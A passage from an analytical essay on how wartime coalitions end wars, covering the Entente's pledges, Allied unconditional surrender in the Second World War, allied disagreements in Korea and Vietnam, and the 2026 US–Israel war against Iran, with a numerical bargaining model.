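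Palmerston was displeased, and most British newspapers opposed peace, but he accepted that it would be wrong to continue the war merely to win more victories if honourable terms were available. French pressure may therefore have settled a question on which the British government was already divided. That pressure continued at the peace congress in Paris, where a British negotiator wrote on 12 March that he had given up his own opinions to accommodate the emperor's.

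*Speaking with one voice* uses the same war to argue that a coalition's readiness to negotiate depends on its members' relative contributions and its recent battles. A study of abandonment, such as Weisiger's, has to leave out cases like this one because France and Britain signed the same peace. Counting only partners that left must therefore understate how often the possibility of leaving decides when a war ends.

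### The pledge of September 1914 and Russia's exit

The September 1914 pledge between Britain, France and Russia also barred each of them from demanding peace terms without the others' prior agreement. It included no penalty for breaking it, but for three years the partners' need for each other and the territory they had promised each other gave them reasons to honour it. The Allies of the Second World War made a similar pledge in 1942.

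Russia was likely to leave the coalition, judging by Weisiger's findings. It fought Germany and Austria-Hungary hundreds of miles from the British and French armies, and its last offensive had failed in the summer of 1917. Germany had also tried to weaken the Russian government from within. In April it arranged for Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, to travel home from exile in Switzerland, expecting him to campaign against the war.

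The Bolsheviks took power in November and immediately called for a general peace without annexations. They felt no obligation to keep the tsar's promises and published the secret treaties to discredit the governments that had signed them. A pledge restrains a government by giving it something to lose, but the Bolsheviks hoped that workers would soon overthrow the rulers of Britain and France, so they placed little value on those rulers' goodwill. They needed peace quickly to stay in power, and much of their army was already going home.

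The talks that opened at Brest-Litovsk in December first concerned a general peace rather than a separate one. The Central Powers said they would accept a peace without annexations if all their enemies joined the negotiations, and the conference paused for ten days to give the Allies a chance to do so. Germany risked little by making this offer because it had little reason to expect the Allies to come, and when they stayed away, it was no longer bound to forgo annexations.

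Germany then relied on force rather than rewards. In February 1918 the chief Russian negotiator, Leon Trotsky, announced that Russia would stop fighting but would not sign the German terms. German troops resumed their advance and met little resistance. Under the treaty of 3 March, Russia gave up Poland, Lithuania and Courland and recognised the independence of Ukraine and Finland, losing about a third of the old empire's population. Russia left because its war value had collapsed, so Germany did not need to offer it anything, whereas in the example A leaves because D offers it more than its partners do.

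Romania had fought beside the Russians and was now alone on its part of the front. It stopped fighting in December 1917 and signed a separate peace in May 1918, although it too had promised not to. Russia's departure had led to Romania's, as happens when each coalition member's chances depend on the others.

The penalty for Romania was mild. It re-entered the war the day before the armistice with Germany. At the peace conference, Allied leaders argued that its separate peace had cancelled their 1916 promises to it, but Romania still received Transylvania, Bukovina and a large part of the Banat. The victors' other reasons for wanting a strong Romania evidently outweighed any wish to make an example of it. Future partners could conclude that a small state forced out of a war would be forgiven.

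The war in the west continued after Russia's exit. Germany moved dozens of divisions to France for its spring offensive, and its success in the east encouraged its leaders to try for victory instead of offering concessions over Belgium or Alsace-Lorraine. But it needed perhaps a million men to hold and exploit so much eastern territory, and a milder treaty would have freed some of them for the west. The treaty's harsh terms also showed the remaining Allies what they could expect if they lost, which made a separate peace look less attractive to them.

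That autumn the Central Powers lost their members one by one. Bulgaria, whose army held most of the Macedonian front with little remaining German help, signed an armistice on 29 September. That day the German high command told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice too, because of both Bulgaria's collapse and German defeats in France. The Ottoman Empire stopped fighting on 30 October, Austria-Hungary on 3 November and Germany on 11 November.

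Exits therefore ended the war within weeks for the Central Powers, whereas the Allies had fought on for a year after losing Russia. This was largely because the remaining members had different prospects if they kept fighting. Britain and France had lost one great power but gained another, the United States, and their chances were improving by the summer of 1918, while Germany had no ally to replace Bulgaria.

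## Unconditional surrender as an agreement among the Allies in the Second World War

The governments that fought Germany in the Second World War also promised one another not to make a separate peace. A year later their leaders went further and demanded unconditional surrender, which meant that a defeated government would put itself in the victors' power without any promise about how they would treat it. This demand was also an agreement among the Allies about how to deal with each other, though most arguments about it concern its effect on the enemy.

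When allies pledge only not to make a separate peace, each can still ask the enemy what terms it might offer, and the others have to guess whether those talks are harmless. If the allies agree to demand unconditional surrender and not to discuss terms at all, any such talks break the agreement, whatever their purpose.

In the running example, a general peace gives A 30, fighting on beside B gives it 25, and fighting on alone gives it 12.1. Suppose peace talks will produce the general peace unless B uses them to leave. A will prefer no talks if it thinks the chance of B leaving is above about 28%.

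If D gives up everything, the partners can also put off dividing the spoils, because A can take anything from 25 to 75 and both partners will still do at least as well as they expected to by fighting. If D makes only a small concession, they would have to agree on the division almost exactly.

The cost is that D loses its reason to stop early. The table shows what bargaining would allow as the coalition's prospects improve.

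| Coalition's chance of winning | Least A and B would jointly accept | Most D would give up | Would D surrender the whole stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 70 | No |
| 0.7 | 60 | 80 | No |
| 0.8 | 70 | 90 | No |
| 0.9 | 80 | 100 | Just |

In every row, a bargain would save the three parties 20. A demand for everything keeps D fighting until the last row. But if no bargain was possible anyway, as in the earlier example where D would use a truce to rearm, the parties fight on with or without the demand.

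D's decision also depends on what it expects after defeat. If it expects the victors to leave it 50 however the war ends, it will surrender once their chance of winning reaches 0.8. If it expects a further punishment as bad as losing the whole stake, it will hold out until their chance reaches 0.95. The victors could therefore shorten a war by describing the treatment they intend, even if they refuse to bargain over it, but they must first agree on that treatment among themselves.

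### From a pledge to a formula

On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the *Declaration by United Nations* (Statutes at Large, 1942). They called complete victory essential and promised not to make a separate armistice or peace. Each pledged its full resources only against the Axis countries (Germany, Italy, Japan and their partners) with which it was already at war, so the Soviet Union could sign and stay neutral towards Japan.

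The signatories also endorsed the Atlantic Charter, in which US President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had renounced territorial gains and opposed any territorial change that the people concerned did not want. The Entente had held its members together with secret promises of land, whereas these governments publicly disclaimed any. But Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, wanted to keep the Baltic states and the part of Poland that he had annexed in 1939 and 1940, and the declaration did not settle whether he could.

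The Allies remained suspicious of one another. In October 1942, with the Germans in Stalingrad and no Allied landing in France, Stalin told his ambassador in London that Churchill seemed to want the Soviet Union beaten so that he could make terms with Germany. The following month the Americans made a deal in North Africa with Admiral François Darlan, a leading French collaborator, which suggested that they might deal with a leading Nazi too. The British and Americans also had reasons to doubt Stalin. He had made a pact with Hitler in 1939, and in February 1942 he had declared that Hitlers come and go but the German people and state remain.

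Roosevelt announced the policy of unconditional surrender at Casablanca, Morocco, on 24 January 1943, after a conference with Churchill. According to the *Transcript of Press Conference* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, he told reporters that peace required the total elimination of German and Japanese war power, which meant the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. He added that this meant destroying their philosophies of conquest but not their populations. Stalin had stayed in Russia to direct an offensive, but Roosevelt said he was confident that the Soviet Union and China had the same aims.

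Strachan argues that the two leaders adopted the policy to placate Stalin, who was demanding a second front in Europe that year, and to keep the Soviet Union from making peace with Germany. An editorial note reproduced in *Casablanca Conference* partly supports this, as it describes Roosevelt as especially impressed by the good effect the phrase would have on the Russians. The policy could reassure Stalin about his allies' intentions, though it could not replace the landing he wanted.

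The leaders were also thinking of 1918, when the German army had marched home claiming to be undefeated. Strachan quotes the political scientist Paul Kecskemeti, who complained in 1958 that the Allies had tried to end the war by doing whatever would have prevented it from starting.

Churchill later said that he had agreed only reluctantly. Cordell Hull, then US secretary of state, recalled that Churchill was dumbfounded, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Unconditional Surrender Of Germany Was The Personal Policy Of Late Mr. Roosevelt*. But editors at the Office of the Historian note that Churchill had proposed the formula to Roosevelt and the military chiefs on 18 January, so at most the timing of the announcement surprised him. He had wanted to leave Italy out of the demand, hoping to split it from Germany, but his cabinet had overruled him.

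### Stalin's objection and the claims left for later

The Soviet government formally accepted the unconditional surrender formula at a conference in Moscow in October 1943. *The British Embassy to the Department of State*, published by the Office of the Historian, records that when the three leaders met at Tehran a month later, Stalin thought the formula was bad tactics towards Germany. He suggested that the Allies work out terms together and make them known to the German people.

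Churchill remembered the remark, though Roosevelt did not, and explained his doubts about acting on it in a telegram, *Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*. The conversation had moved on to Stalin's proposal to shoot 50,000 Germans, and Churchill was not at all certain that learning Stalin's intentions would reassure Germans.

Publishing terms would also have forced the three Allies to settle them. According to the *Bohlen Minutes*, the American interpreter's record, Stalin seemed at dinner on 28 November to favour breaking up Germany and thought all of Churchill's proposed controls on it too weak. He wanted Poland to extend west to the river Oder. When a mistranslation made him think that Roosevelt had raised the Baltic states, he answered that their future was not open to discussion. Churchill used three matches to show how Poland might move westwards, and Stalin agreed only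 to look into it further. According to the Office of the Historian, when Stalin was asked at another point in the conference what territory the Soviet Union wanted, he replied, "when the time comes, we will speak."

Stalin had good reason to wait, because his army was advancing and he could expect to hold more of eastern Europe later. By postponing the subject, Roosevelt and Churchill avoided a quarrel while they still needed the Red Army, but they also let Stalin strengthen his position. They probably could not have done much better by pressing him, since they had few troops on the European mainland and none near Poland.

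Fourteen months later, at Yalta, Stalin was still asking whether his partners definitely agreed to dismember Germany and what form this would take, according to the conference minutes reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. He said they agreed on unconditional surrender itself.

Agreeing to demand unconditional surrender did not stop the Allies from suspecting each other. In 1943 the Soviet Union sponsored a Free Germany Committee of exiled communists and prisoners of war, which called on Germans to overthrow Hitler and withdraw to their own borders. The History Reader's *Unconditional Surrender* describes its offshoot, a league of captured German officers who believed that Germany and Russia shared strong interests. Stalin could therefore keep another approach open while formally rejecting any deal.

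Hitler's refusal to negotiate with Stalin probably did as much as the demand for unconditional surrender to keep the Soviet Union in the war. Japan repeatedly urged him to make peace with Stalin so that he could concentrate on Britain and the United States. Because he refused, the Allies never found out whether their agreement would survive a generous German offer.

### Terms for Italy and the smaller enemies

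The Allies soon gave terms to a government that was ready to change sides. Italy's king dismissed Benito Mussolini on 25 July 1943, and the new prime minister, Marshal Pietro Badoglio, secretly sent a general to negotiate. Under the armistice of 3 September, Italy accepted a list of military conditions. The Allies also told Italy that the more it helped against Germany, the more they would ease its treatment. Badoglio objected to the words "surrender unconditionally" in a longer document, which he signed only at the end of the month. Italy kept its king and government, and in October it declared war on Germany.

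Stalin approved the Italian terms, but he complained in August that his allies made agreements with each other and informed him as a passive third party. They then allowed him little part in running occupied Italy. He gave them just as little say in Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary a year later, when his own army was the occupier.

Critics of unconditional surrender point out that more than six weeks passed between Mussolini's fall and the announcement of the armistice on 8 September. Germany used the time to move divisions into Italy, then disarmed most of the Italian army and occupied Rome. The Allies' reluctance to name terms caused some of the delay. Badoglio caused more, because he feared the Germans and wanted a large Allied landing near Rome before he committed himself.

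In the spring of 1944 Britain suggested exempting Germany's smaller partners from unconditional surrender, and the Soviet government agreed. Roosevelt refused, as Hull noted in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*. In another letter, *The Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*, Hull warned him that the Soviet government would not understand the refusal. It had already set conditions for Finland without American objection, and it saw a military advantage in doing the same for Romania and Hungary. Hull warned that the United States might be accused of making the Red Army's task harder.

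Roosevelt then accepted that the Allies might make exceptions to the principle, but he would not change it. This was sensible for a coalition, because an exception that all three governments approved did not threaten any of them, whereas a general permission to negotiate might have.

Romania changed sides in August 1944, after a Soviet offensive broke through its front. In the armistice it gave up Bessarabia and northern Bukovina, promised the Soviet Union $300 million in goods, and sent at least twelve divisions against Germany. In return the Allies promised it most or all of Transylvania, subject to the final peace. Finland left the German side in September, losing a lot of territory but avoiding a general occupation. The terms given to Romania and Finland were the sort of selective concessions that Crawford recommends for splitting a coalition, and they helped deprive Germany of Romania's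 oil. Hungary's ruler tried to follow in October, but the Germans kidnapped his son and replaced his government.

Offering terms was not enough by itself to get a country out of the war. Finland rejected the Soviet conditions in April 1944 and accepted similar ones only after further defeats. Each country that left the war also had someone in authority who wanted peace and could order the army to stop fighting.

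### The quarrel over Bern

Even a coalition that refuses to negotiate terms has to talk to the enemy about how its forces will surrender. In March 1945 Karl Wolff, the senior SS general in Italy, met Allen Dulles of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, in Switzerland. Wolff wanted to arrange the surrender of the German forces in northern Italy. According to Herbert Feis's *Churchill Roosevelt Stalin*, the OSS reported that it had just listened and told Wolff that the Allies were interested only in unconditional surrender.

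The Americans and British told Moscow about the contacts. They would not let Soviet officers attend the preliminary meetings in Switzerland but offered them a place at any later talks at Allied headquarters in Caserta, near Naples. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that the contacts stop. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Operation Sunrise Crossword* reproduces the letters that Roosevelt and Stalin then exchanged.

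Roosevelt maintained that the meeting had served only to make contact, and that any surrender would be unconditional and have no political implications. He said he could not let a Soviet objection cause a delay that would cost American lives, and he compared the case to a German garrison offering to surrender to the Soviets at Königsberg or Danzig.

Stalin rejected the comparison. He replied on 29 March that the garrisons in those cities were surrounded and faced destruction, while the Germans in Italy were not, so they must have had some larger political aim. He claimed that Germany had already used the talks to move three divisions to the Soviet front. On 3 April he accused the British and Americans of promising the Germans easier terms in return for letting their troops advance into Germany unopposed. In his last letter he pointed out that the Germans had 147 divisions in the east and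 could have spared 15 or 20 for the west. Instead, he wrote, they fought over an obscure Czechoslovak railway station while giving up Mannheim and Kassel without resistance.

Roosevelt answered that the last of the three divisions had begun to leave Italy around 25 February, more than two weeks before anyone heard of a possible surrender. He expressed "bitter resentment" towards Stalin's informers and suggested that Wolff might have wanted to divide the Allies from the start.

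No evidence has emerged of the bargain that Stalin alleged. Fear of Soviet revenge for what they had done in the east gave Germans an obvious reason to resist harder there. But Roosevelt's claim that there had been no negotiations of any kind was too strong. Two Allied generals had met Wolff on 19 March to discuss how a surrender might come about, and *Memoranda for President Sunrise*, published in a CIA journal, later called the contacts "negotiations".

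Stalin also had reason to object even if there was no secret promise. If D surrenders one front to A unconditionally, A can advance quickly and claim more of the spoils while D keeps fighting B. He proposed that each ally be allowed to attend any talks the other held with the Germans about surrender. This would have let each partner check what the other was doing, but it would have caused some delay.

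The dispute still caused delay. Wolff had believed he could deliver northern Italy by 16 April, according to a US Army history on ibiblio. He was probably too hopeful, because General Heinrich von Vietinghoff, who commanded the troops, wanted conditions that the Allies would not grant. The Allies were determined that no German unit would march home in formation as in 1918. On 20 April the British and American chiefs of staff ordered the OSS to break off contact, partly because of the trouble with Moscow. They relented within days, and Vietinghoff's envoy signed at Caserta on 29 April with a Soviet general present. Under the agreement, reproduced in *Surrender of Caserta (4-29-45)* (1945), any general surrender that the Allies imposed on Germany would replace it.

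When Hitler's successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, tried to surrender only to the western Allies in May, General Dwight Eisenhower refused, although accepting might have saved some of his soldiers. The Germans surrendered on all fronts at Reims on 7 May. In a message that day to the new US president, Harry Truman, reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*, Stalin wrote that he was not sure the German armies in the east would obey. The Allies held a second signing in Berlin. They remained suspicious of each other to the end, but the western Allies refused a separate peace when Germany offered one.

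### The price of Soviet help against Japan

The Allies still had to defeat Japan, with which the Soviet Union was not yet at war. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin agreed to attack Japan two or three months after Germany surrendered. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill promised him southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands, a naval base at Port Arthur, special rights in the port of Dairen, and a share in running the main railways of Manchuria. Outer Mongolia would stay under Soviet influence.

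Like the Treaty of London, under which Italy entered the First World War in return for promises of territory, the agreement was secret and hard to reconcile with the principles the partners had proclaimed, and much of what it promised belonged to other countries. Port Arthur, Dairen and the railways were in China, an ally whose government had not taken part. Roosevelt promised to obtain its consent afterwards.

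The promise also gave Stalin an interest in preventing an early peace. Britain and the United States had agreed to meet his claims after Japan's defeat, so a compromise before he entered the war might have left him with nothing. Japan nevertheless hoped that he would mediate. In a July telegram that also appears in *America at war! (1941–)*, its foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, instructed his ambassador in Moscow to take every opportunity to explain Japan's position to Molotov. Japan could offer little to match the territory promised at Yalta. Stalin kept its diplomats waiting, told Truman about their approach, and moved his army east.

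Roosevelt's hope that the Soviets would join the war against Japan may also have helped to contain the quarrel over Bern. Weapons and Warfare's *Churchill, Roosevelt, and Stalin at the Yalta Conference, February 1945* suggests that he did not want to risk the alliance just as they were taking their first step towards that war. On 5 April, between two of Stalin's angry letters, the Soviet Union announced that it would not renew its neutrality pact with Japan.

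### Whether the formula prolonged the war with Germany

About half of the German soldiers who died in the war were killed after July 1944, when Germany had little chance of winning. Critics of unconditional surrender blame it for some of those deaths and for the many Allied and civilian deaths in the same months. Another US Army history on ibiblio reports that by early 1944, intelligence showed that enemy leaders were using fear of Allied demands to stiffen their people's resistance. Hull and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, tried to get Roosevelt to modify the formula. In March the US chiefs of staff urged him to restate it in a way that would reassure ordinary Germans, but he preferred to leave it as it was.

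The critics also argue that the demand for unconditional surrender weakened the Germans who wanted to overthrow Hitler. The conspirators who tried to kill him on 20 July 1944 had asked the Allies for some assurance to show hesitant generals, and received none. A general who expected the Allies to treat Germany the same with or without Hitler had less reason to risk his life.

But the assurance that many conspirators wanted would have split the coalition. In the spring of 1944 some of them told Dulles that they would let the British and Americans into Germany if they could go on fighting the Soviets. Accepting this offer would have meant making the separate peace that Stalin feared. Carl Goerdeler, their choice for chancellor, had hoped to keep Austria and recover Germany's eastern border of 1914. Restoring that border would have required Poland to give up land to the country that had invaded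 it.

A simple statement of how the Allies would treat a defeated Germany might have been safer, and the US chiefs wanted one. General John Hilldring, the War Department's director of civil affairs, doubted that the Allies should bind themselves in advance. After 1918, Germans had complained that the victors broke the promises in Wilson's Fourteen Points. The larger difficulty was that the three governments had not agreed on what to say. Stalin intended harsher treatment than a mild statement would have suggested, and a truthful statement might have frightened Germans more than silence did.

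The German government also never made the Allies an acceptable offer. Hitler would not consider any settlement that his enemies might have signed. In January 1945 his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, acting on his own initiative, sent emissaries to Bern and Stockholm, but according to the US Army history on ibiblio, one failed to make proper contact and publicity ruined the other's mission.

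The Allies would not have trusted a better offer either, and Reiter explains their pursuit of total victory chiefly by this distrust. Britain refused to seek terms in the summer of 1940, although France had fallen and Britain's own prospects looked dreadful. A government that learned only from the battlefield should have lowered its demands, but Churchill believed that Hitler would use any peace to make Britain helpless. Hitler had broken the Munich agreement within six months, and he later broke his pact with Stalin in less than two years. In the running example's terms, the Allies and Hitler had no settlement range for the formula to destroy.

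The critics' case would therefore be stronger if a coup had succeeded. Even so, fear of Allied intentions probably made some officers slower to act against Hitler and some soldiers slower to surrender. Nobody can reliably estimate how many weeks of fighting this added, and fear of the Red Army and of Hitler's executioners had much the same effect.

### Japan and the emperor

The critics have better evidence in the case of Japan, because its leaders were already looking for a way to end the war. Togo told his ambassador in July 1945 that Japan would have to fight on as long as its enemies insisted on unconditional surrender. Many Japanese feared above all that the victors would abolish the throne or try Emperor Hirohito as a war criminal. Stimson wanted to promise that Japan could keep its dynasty. A draft of the Allied call for surrender included such a promise, but Truman and his secretary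 of state, James Byrnes, removed it.

On 26 July the Allies issued a call from Potsdam for Japan to surrender. The Office of the Historian's *Final Documents* lists the leaders of the United States, China and Britain as having approved it, but not Stalin, whose country was still officially neutral in the war with Japan. The Allies applied the words "unconditional surrender" to Japan's armed forces, but they also set out terms, including a limited occupation and a government that the Japanese would freely choose. The terms did not mention the emperor's future. The absence of Stalin's name from the call encouraged Foreign Minister Togo to go on hoping for Soviet mediation.

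On 10 August, Japan offered to accept the terms of the Potsdam Declaration if the emperor kept his prerogatives. US Secretary of State James Byrnes answered that the emperor would be subject to the Allied supreme commander, without promising to keep him or threatening to remove him. Japan surrendered on 14 August, and Hirohito stayed on the throne. Critics ask why the Allies could not have said this in July, before the atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

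Japan's internal discussions make it doubtful that an earlier promise to keep the emperor would have been enough to end the war. When the ambassador in Moscow suggested in July that Japan accept unconditional surrender with an exception for the imperial house, Foreign Minister Togo turned him down. On 9 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war, the six members of Japan's supreme war council were still evenly split. Three would surrender if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own troops, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit an occupation. Hirohito had to break the deadlock himself. An earlier promise might have strengthened those who wanted peace, but the military leaders still believed they could win better terms by making an invasion bloody, and they could block a decision.

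The Soviet Union was in less of a hurry than its partners to end the war with Japan. On the night of 10 August Molotov told the American ambassador that he was sceptical of Japan's offer and that the Soviet advance into Manchuria would continue. He then asked that the Soviet Union have a say in choosing the supreme commander, and suggested that there might be two. The ambassador refused, and Stalin withdrew the request within hours. The United States had done most of the fighting against Japan and could accept its surrender without Stalin.

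## Who decides when partners disagree: Korea, Vietnam and Iran

Even a weak partner often has more power over the end of a war than Stalin had over Japan's surrender. It may be able to fight on alone, wreck a truce others have signed, or withhold consent the others need. But a partner that relies on others for arms and money may not be able to carry out its threats.

Suppose A, now the stronger partner in the running example, agrees with D on a peace that gives A 40, B 15 and D 45. Compared with A and B fighting on together, A and D each gain 15 and B loses 10. How much compensation B needs before it will cooperate depends on what B could do otherwise.

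| What B can do | What B expects from doing it | Payment B needs to accept the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Only comply | 15 | 0 |
| Fight on alone with a 0.3 chance of winning | 10 | 0 |
| Fight on alone with a 0.4 chance of winning | 16 | 1 |
| Attack D, with an even chance of restarting the whole war | 18 | 3 |
| Refuse to sign, which keeps the whole war going | 25 | 10 |

If B fights on alone, A keeps its 40 and B loses 8 in fighting D for the other 60. This is worthwhile for B only if its chance of winning is above about 38%, and A can usually push the chance below that by stopping ammunition deliveries.

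B needs less strength to wreck the truce, because it only has to draw A back into the war. If B loses 2 by attacking, an attack is worth trying whenever the chance of restarting the war is better than one in five. At even odds, B would gain 3 on average from an attack and A would lose 7.5, so A does better to give B an amount between 3 and 7.5 to refrain.

A can also threaten to punish B. A penalty of more than 3 would be enough, but cutting off B's supplies might let D overrun B and take part of A's 40 as well, so B may doubt the threat. A partner's weakness can therefore protect it from punishment, as it did in Korea.

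### Korea and the price of Rhee's restraint

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The United States led a United Nations force to defend the South, and China entered on North Korea's side that autumn. Truce talks began in July 1951, with the front close to where the war had started. By the following spring the main remaining dispute was over prisoners. China and North Korea wanted all of theirs back, and the United States would not return men who refused to go.

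South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had a larger objection, which was that an armistice would leave Korea divided and a Chinese army in the North. The Americans had tried to unify the country in the autumn of 1950 and gave up that aim after China intervened, but Rhee still held to it.

By 1953 South Koreans made up more than half of the UN force and held most of the front. Rhee threatened to withdraw them from the UN Command and march north alone. His army relied on the United States for ammunition, fuel and air support, so he had little chance of winning without American help, but he had a much better chance of wrecking the truce.

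President Dwight Eisenhower tried to win Rhee's cooperation by offering, on 6 June 1953, to negotiate a defence treaty after the armistice and to continue economic aid. Two days later the negotiators agreed that a neutral commission would take charge of the prisoners who refused to go home. On 18 June, South Korean guards acting on Rhee's orders let more than 25,000 of these prisoners escape.

China and North Korea asked whether the UN Command could control its own ally. In July the Chinese launched their largest offensive in two years, mainly against South Korean divisions, which showed Rhee what fighting alone would be like. American officers had drawn up a plan to remove him, but Eisenhower's government preferred to bargain. Overthrowing Rhee or withholding supplies from his army could have opened the front to the Chinese.

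After more than two weeks of talks with an American envoy, Rhee promised not to obstruct the armistice, though he still refused to sign it. In return he got a firmer promise of the treaty, an initial $200 million in aid and support for an army of about twenty divisions. The UN, North Korean and Chinese commanders signed the armistice on 27 July.

The United States and South Korea signed their defence treaty that October. In approving it, the US Senate specified that the United States had to help only against an outside attack, and only on territory it recognised as lawfully under South Korean control. Rhee therefore could not count on the treaty for American help if he started another war to take the North. In 1954 he also agreed to leave his army under the UN Command, so the agreements that rewarded his restraint also made it harder for him to abandon it.

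The communist partners had the opposite problem, because North Korea suffered most but had the least say. American bombers were destroying the country, and by 1952 its leader, Kim Il Sung, was ready to settle. Mao Zedong told him it would be a mistake to give in under bombardment, and Stalin supported Mao. The Soviet Union supplied weapons and secretly sent pilots, but it lost few men while the war tied down American forces. China and North Korea needed Soviet weapons, so they could not easily ignore Stalin.

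Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Two weeks later his successors wrote to Mao and Kim to urge an end to the war, and on 30 March China's premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed sending prisoners who refused repatriation to a neutral country.

Stanley (2009), in *Ending the Korean War*, explains the war's end mainly by changes of this kind. She uses "governing coalition" to mean the small domestic group that makes a country's foreign policy, not a group of states. A war can continue because this group still prefers to fight, misreads the available information or is trapped by its own earlier decisions. Stanley argues that the group often has to change before expectations shift enough for the two sides to find terms they can both accept. She traces these obstacles and changes in the United States, where Eisenhower had taken office in January, and in China and the Soviet Union.

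Her account explains the breakthrough of 1953 better than Rhee's conduct does. The talks lasted two years, and his obstruction accounts for at most the last seven weeks. Eisenhower later credited his hints that he might use nuclear weapons, but he sent the best-known ones in May, after the Soviet letter and Zhou's proposal. China was also tired of the war and might have compromised anyway.

Stanley's explanation also overlaps with one based on bargaining between partners, because Stalin's death both changed the Soviet government and removed the member of the communist coalition most able to keep the other two fighting.

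### Vietnam and the value of a private promise

Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, was in a weaker position than Rhee because the United States wanted to leave Vietnam. The last American ground combat troops had gone home in August 1972. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, was negotiating secretly near Paris with Le Duc Tho of North Vietnam, and no South Vietnamese took part.

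On 8 October, Tho dropped North Vietnam's demand that Thieu step down before a ceasefire. Under the draft that followed, the United States would withdraw its remaining forces within 60 days and recover its prisoners, and Thieu's government would stay in place while it negotiated with the southern communists. North Vietnam could keep its soldiers, perhaps 150,000 of them, in the South.

Kissinger took the draft to Saigon, the southern capital, hoping to sign an agreement by the end of the month. Thieu rejected it on 22 October. He objected mainly to the northern troops and to a proposed council of reconciliation, which he thought would become a coalition government with the communists.

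Thieu could delay the American withdrawal from Vietnam but not prevent it. A ceasefire required his army to stop shooting, and if he had publicly accused Nixon of betrayal, he would have embarrassed him just before the presidential election on 7 November. Nixon let the signing date pass. Later in November, Kissinger brought Tho 69 changes that Saigon wanted, and Tho responded by reopening concessions he had already made.

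One of those concessions had hurt North Vietnam's southern partner. The October draft freed American prisoners but left the fate of the many communists in Saigon's jails to later talks among the South Vietnamese. By raising the issue again, Hanoi could make the terms less damaging to its partner, as Washington was trying to do for Thieu.

The talks broke down on 13 December. Nixon bombed Hanoi and the port of Haiphong from 18 to 29 December, and on 27 January 1973 the parties signed an agreement that closely resembled the October draft. The new text had firmer wording on the demilitarised zone between North and South and made the council sound less like a government, but it still let northern troops stay in the South.

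The main changes were outside the text. Nixon had won reelection and had rushed aircraft, tanks and artillery to South Vietnam before an agreement could restrict deliveries. He also had little time left, because in early January the Democratic caucuses in both houses of Congress had voted to cut off money for the war once the prisoners were safe.

In private letters, Nixon assured Thieu that the United States would retaliate forcefully if North Vietnam broke the agreement. In mid-January he added that he would sign without Thieu if he had to, and that American aid would then stop. Thieu gave way a few days before the signing.

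The bombing may have been aimed partly at Thieu, since it showed him that Nixon was prepared to use force. The small changes in the text suggest that it won few concessions from Hanoi. But Hanoi had been backing away from its October terms, and the bombing may have helped to restore them.

Thieu did not have to trust Nixon much to accept his promise. Suppose A offers B a promise worth 12 for signing a peace that leaves B with 15. If B can keep the war going by refusing, and expects 25 from doing so, the promise has to make up a loss of 10, so B must be at least 83% sure that A will keep it. But if A can sign alone and will cut off B's supplies, B may expect less than 15 from refusing. B should then accept the promise even if it thinks A will probably break it.

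The letters were secret and did not bind Congress. Both Vietnamese sides broke the ceasefire almost at once. In June 1973 Congress banned American military action in Indochina starting 15 August, and it later reduced aid. Nixon resigned in August 1974, and North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975.

Rhee had obtained a treaty that the Senate approved, and American troops stayed where a new invasion would run into them, so the American promise was much easier to believe. South Vietnam would have been harder to protect even with a treaty, because the Paris agreement left an enemy army inside the country, while the Korean armistice left none behind South Korea's front. The Senate of 1973 was also very unlikely to approve a treaty for Thieu.

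North Vietnam also depended on the Soviet Union and China for its weapons. In 1972 both wanted better relations with Washington. But they were rivals, and neither wanted to lose influence in Hanoi to the other, so Hanoi could resist their pressure more easily than a state with one supplier could.

### The war against Iran: shared targets and different aims

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, soon distinguished between their campaigns. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, he told Congress that the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was one of a series of "Israeli operations", while the Americans were concentrating on Iran's missiles, drones and navy.

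American aims shifted in the first days. President Donald Trump called for regime change at the start, but on 9 March he said the United States had already achieved most of its military goals. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of setting back Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. On 10 March, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel hoped to enable Iranians to "cast off the yoke of tyranny".

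The war also affected the partners differently. An Iranian ballistic missile can reach Israel in about nine minutes, but Iran has no missile that can reach the American mainland. Early in March 82% of Israelis supported the war, while polls found only a minority of Americans in favour. Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and was attacking Gulf Arab states that depend on American protection. Another week of war therefore damaged American interests as well as adding to American military spending.

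The first open dispute was over Israel's bombing of Iranian energy facilities. On 9 March, American officials told Israel that they were "not happy" and that it should not do so again without approval. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was milder in public. When reporters asked about Israeli strikes on fuel depots near Tehran, he said that where the Israelis had different objectives, they had pursued them.

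Officials from both countries told the Journal that Israel would stop whenever the United States did, though some in the White House worried that it would want to go on. A person briefed on the operation said Israel was fighting as if every day were the last, because it knew that Trump could end the war at any time. Dependence on the United States may therefore have made Israel quicker to use force while it still could, even if it also made Israel easier to stop.

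### Killing the people who might negotiate

Later in March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. He had a reputation for dealing pragmatically with foreign diplomats and rival factions at home, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran rejects de-escalation as Israel kills Iranian security chief*. The Week's *Israel kills 2 top Iran officials as Trump faces dissent* quotes CNN's assessment that his death might make negotiations harder and prolong the war.

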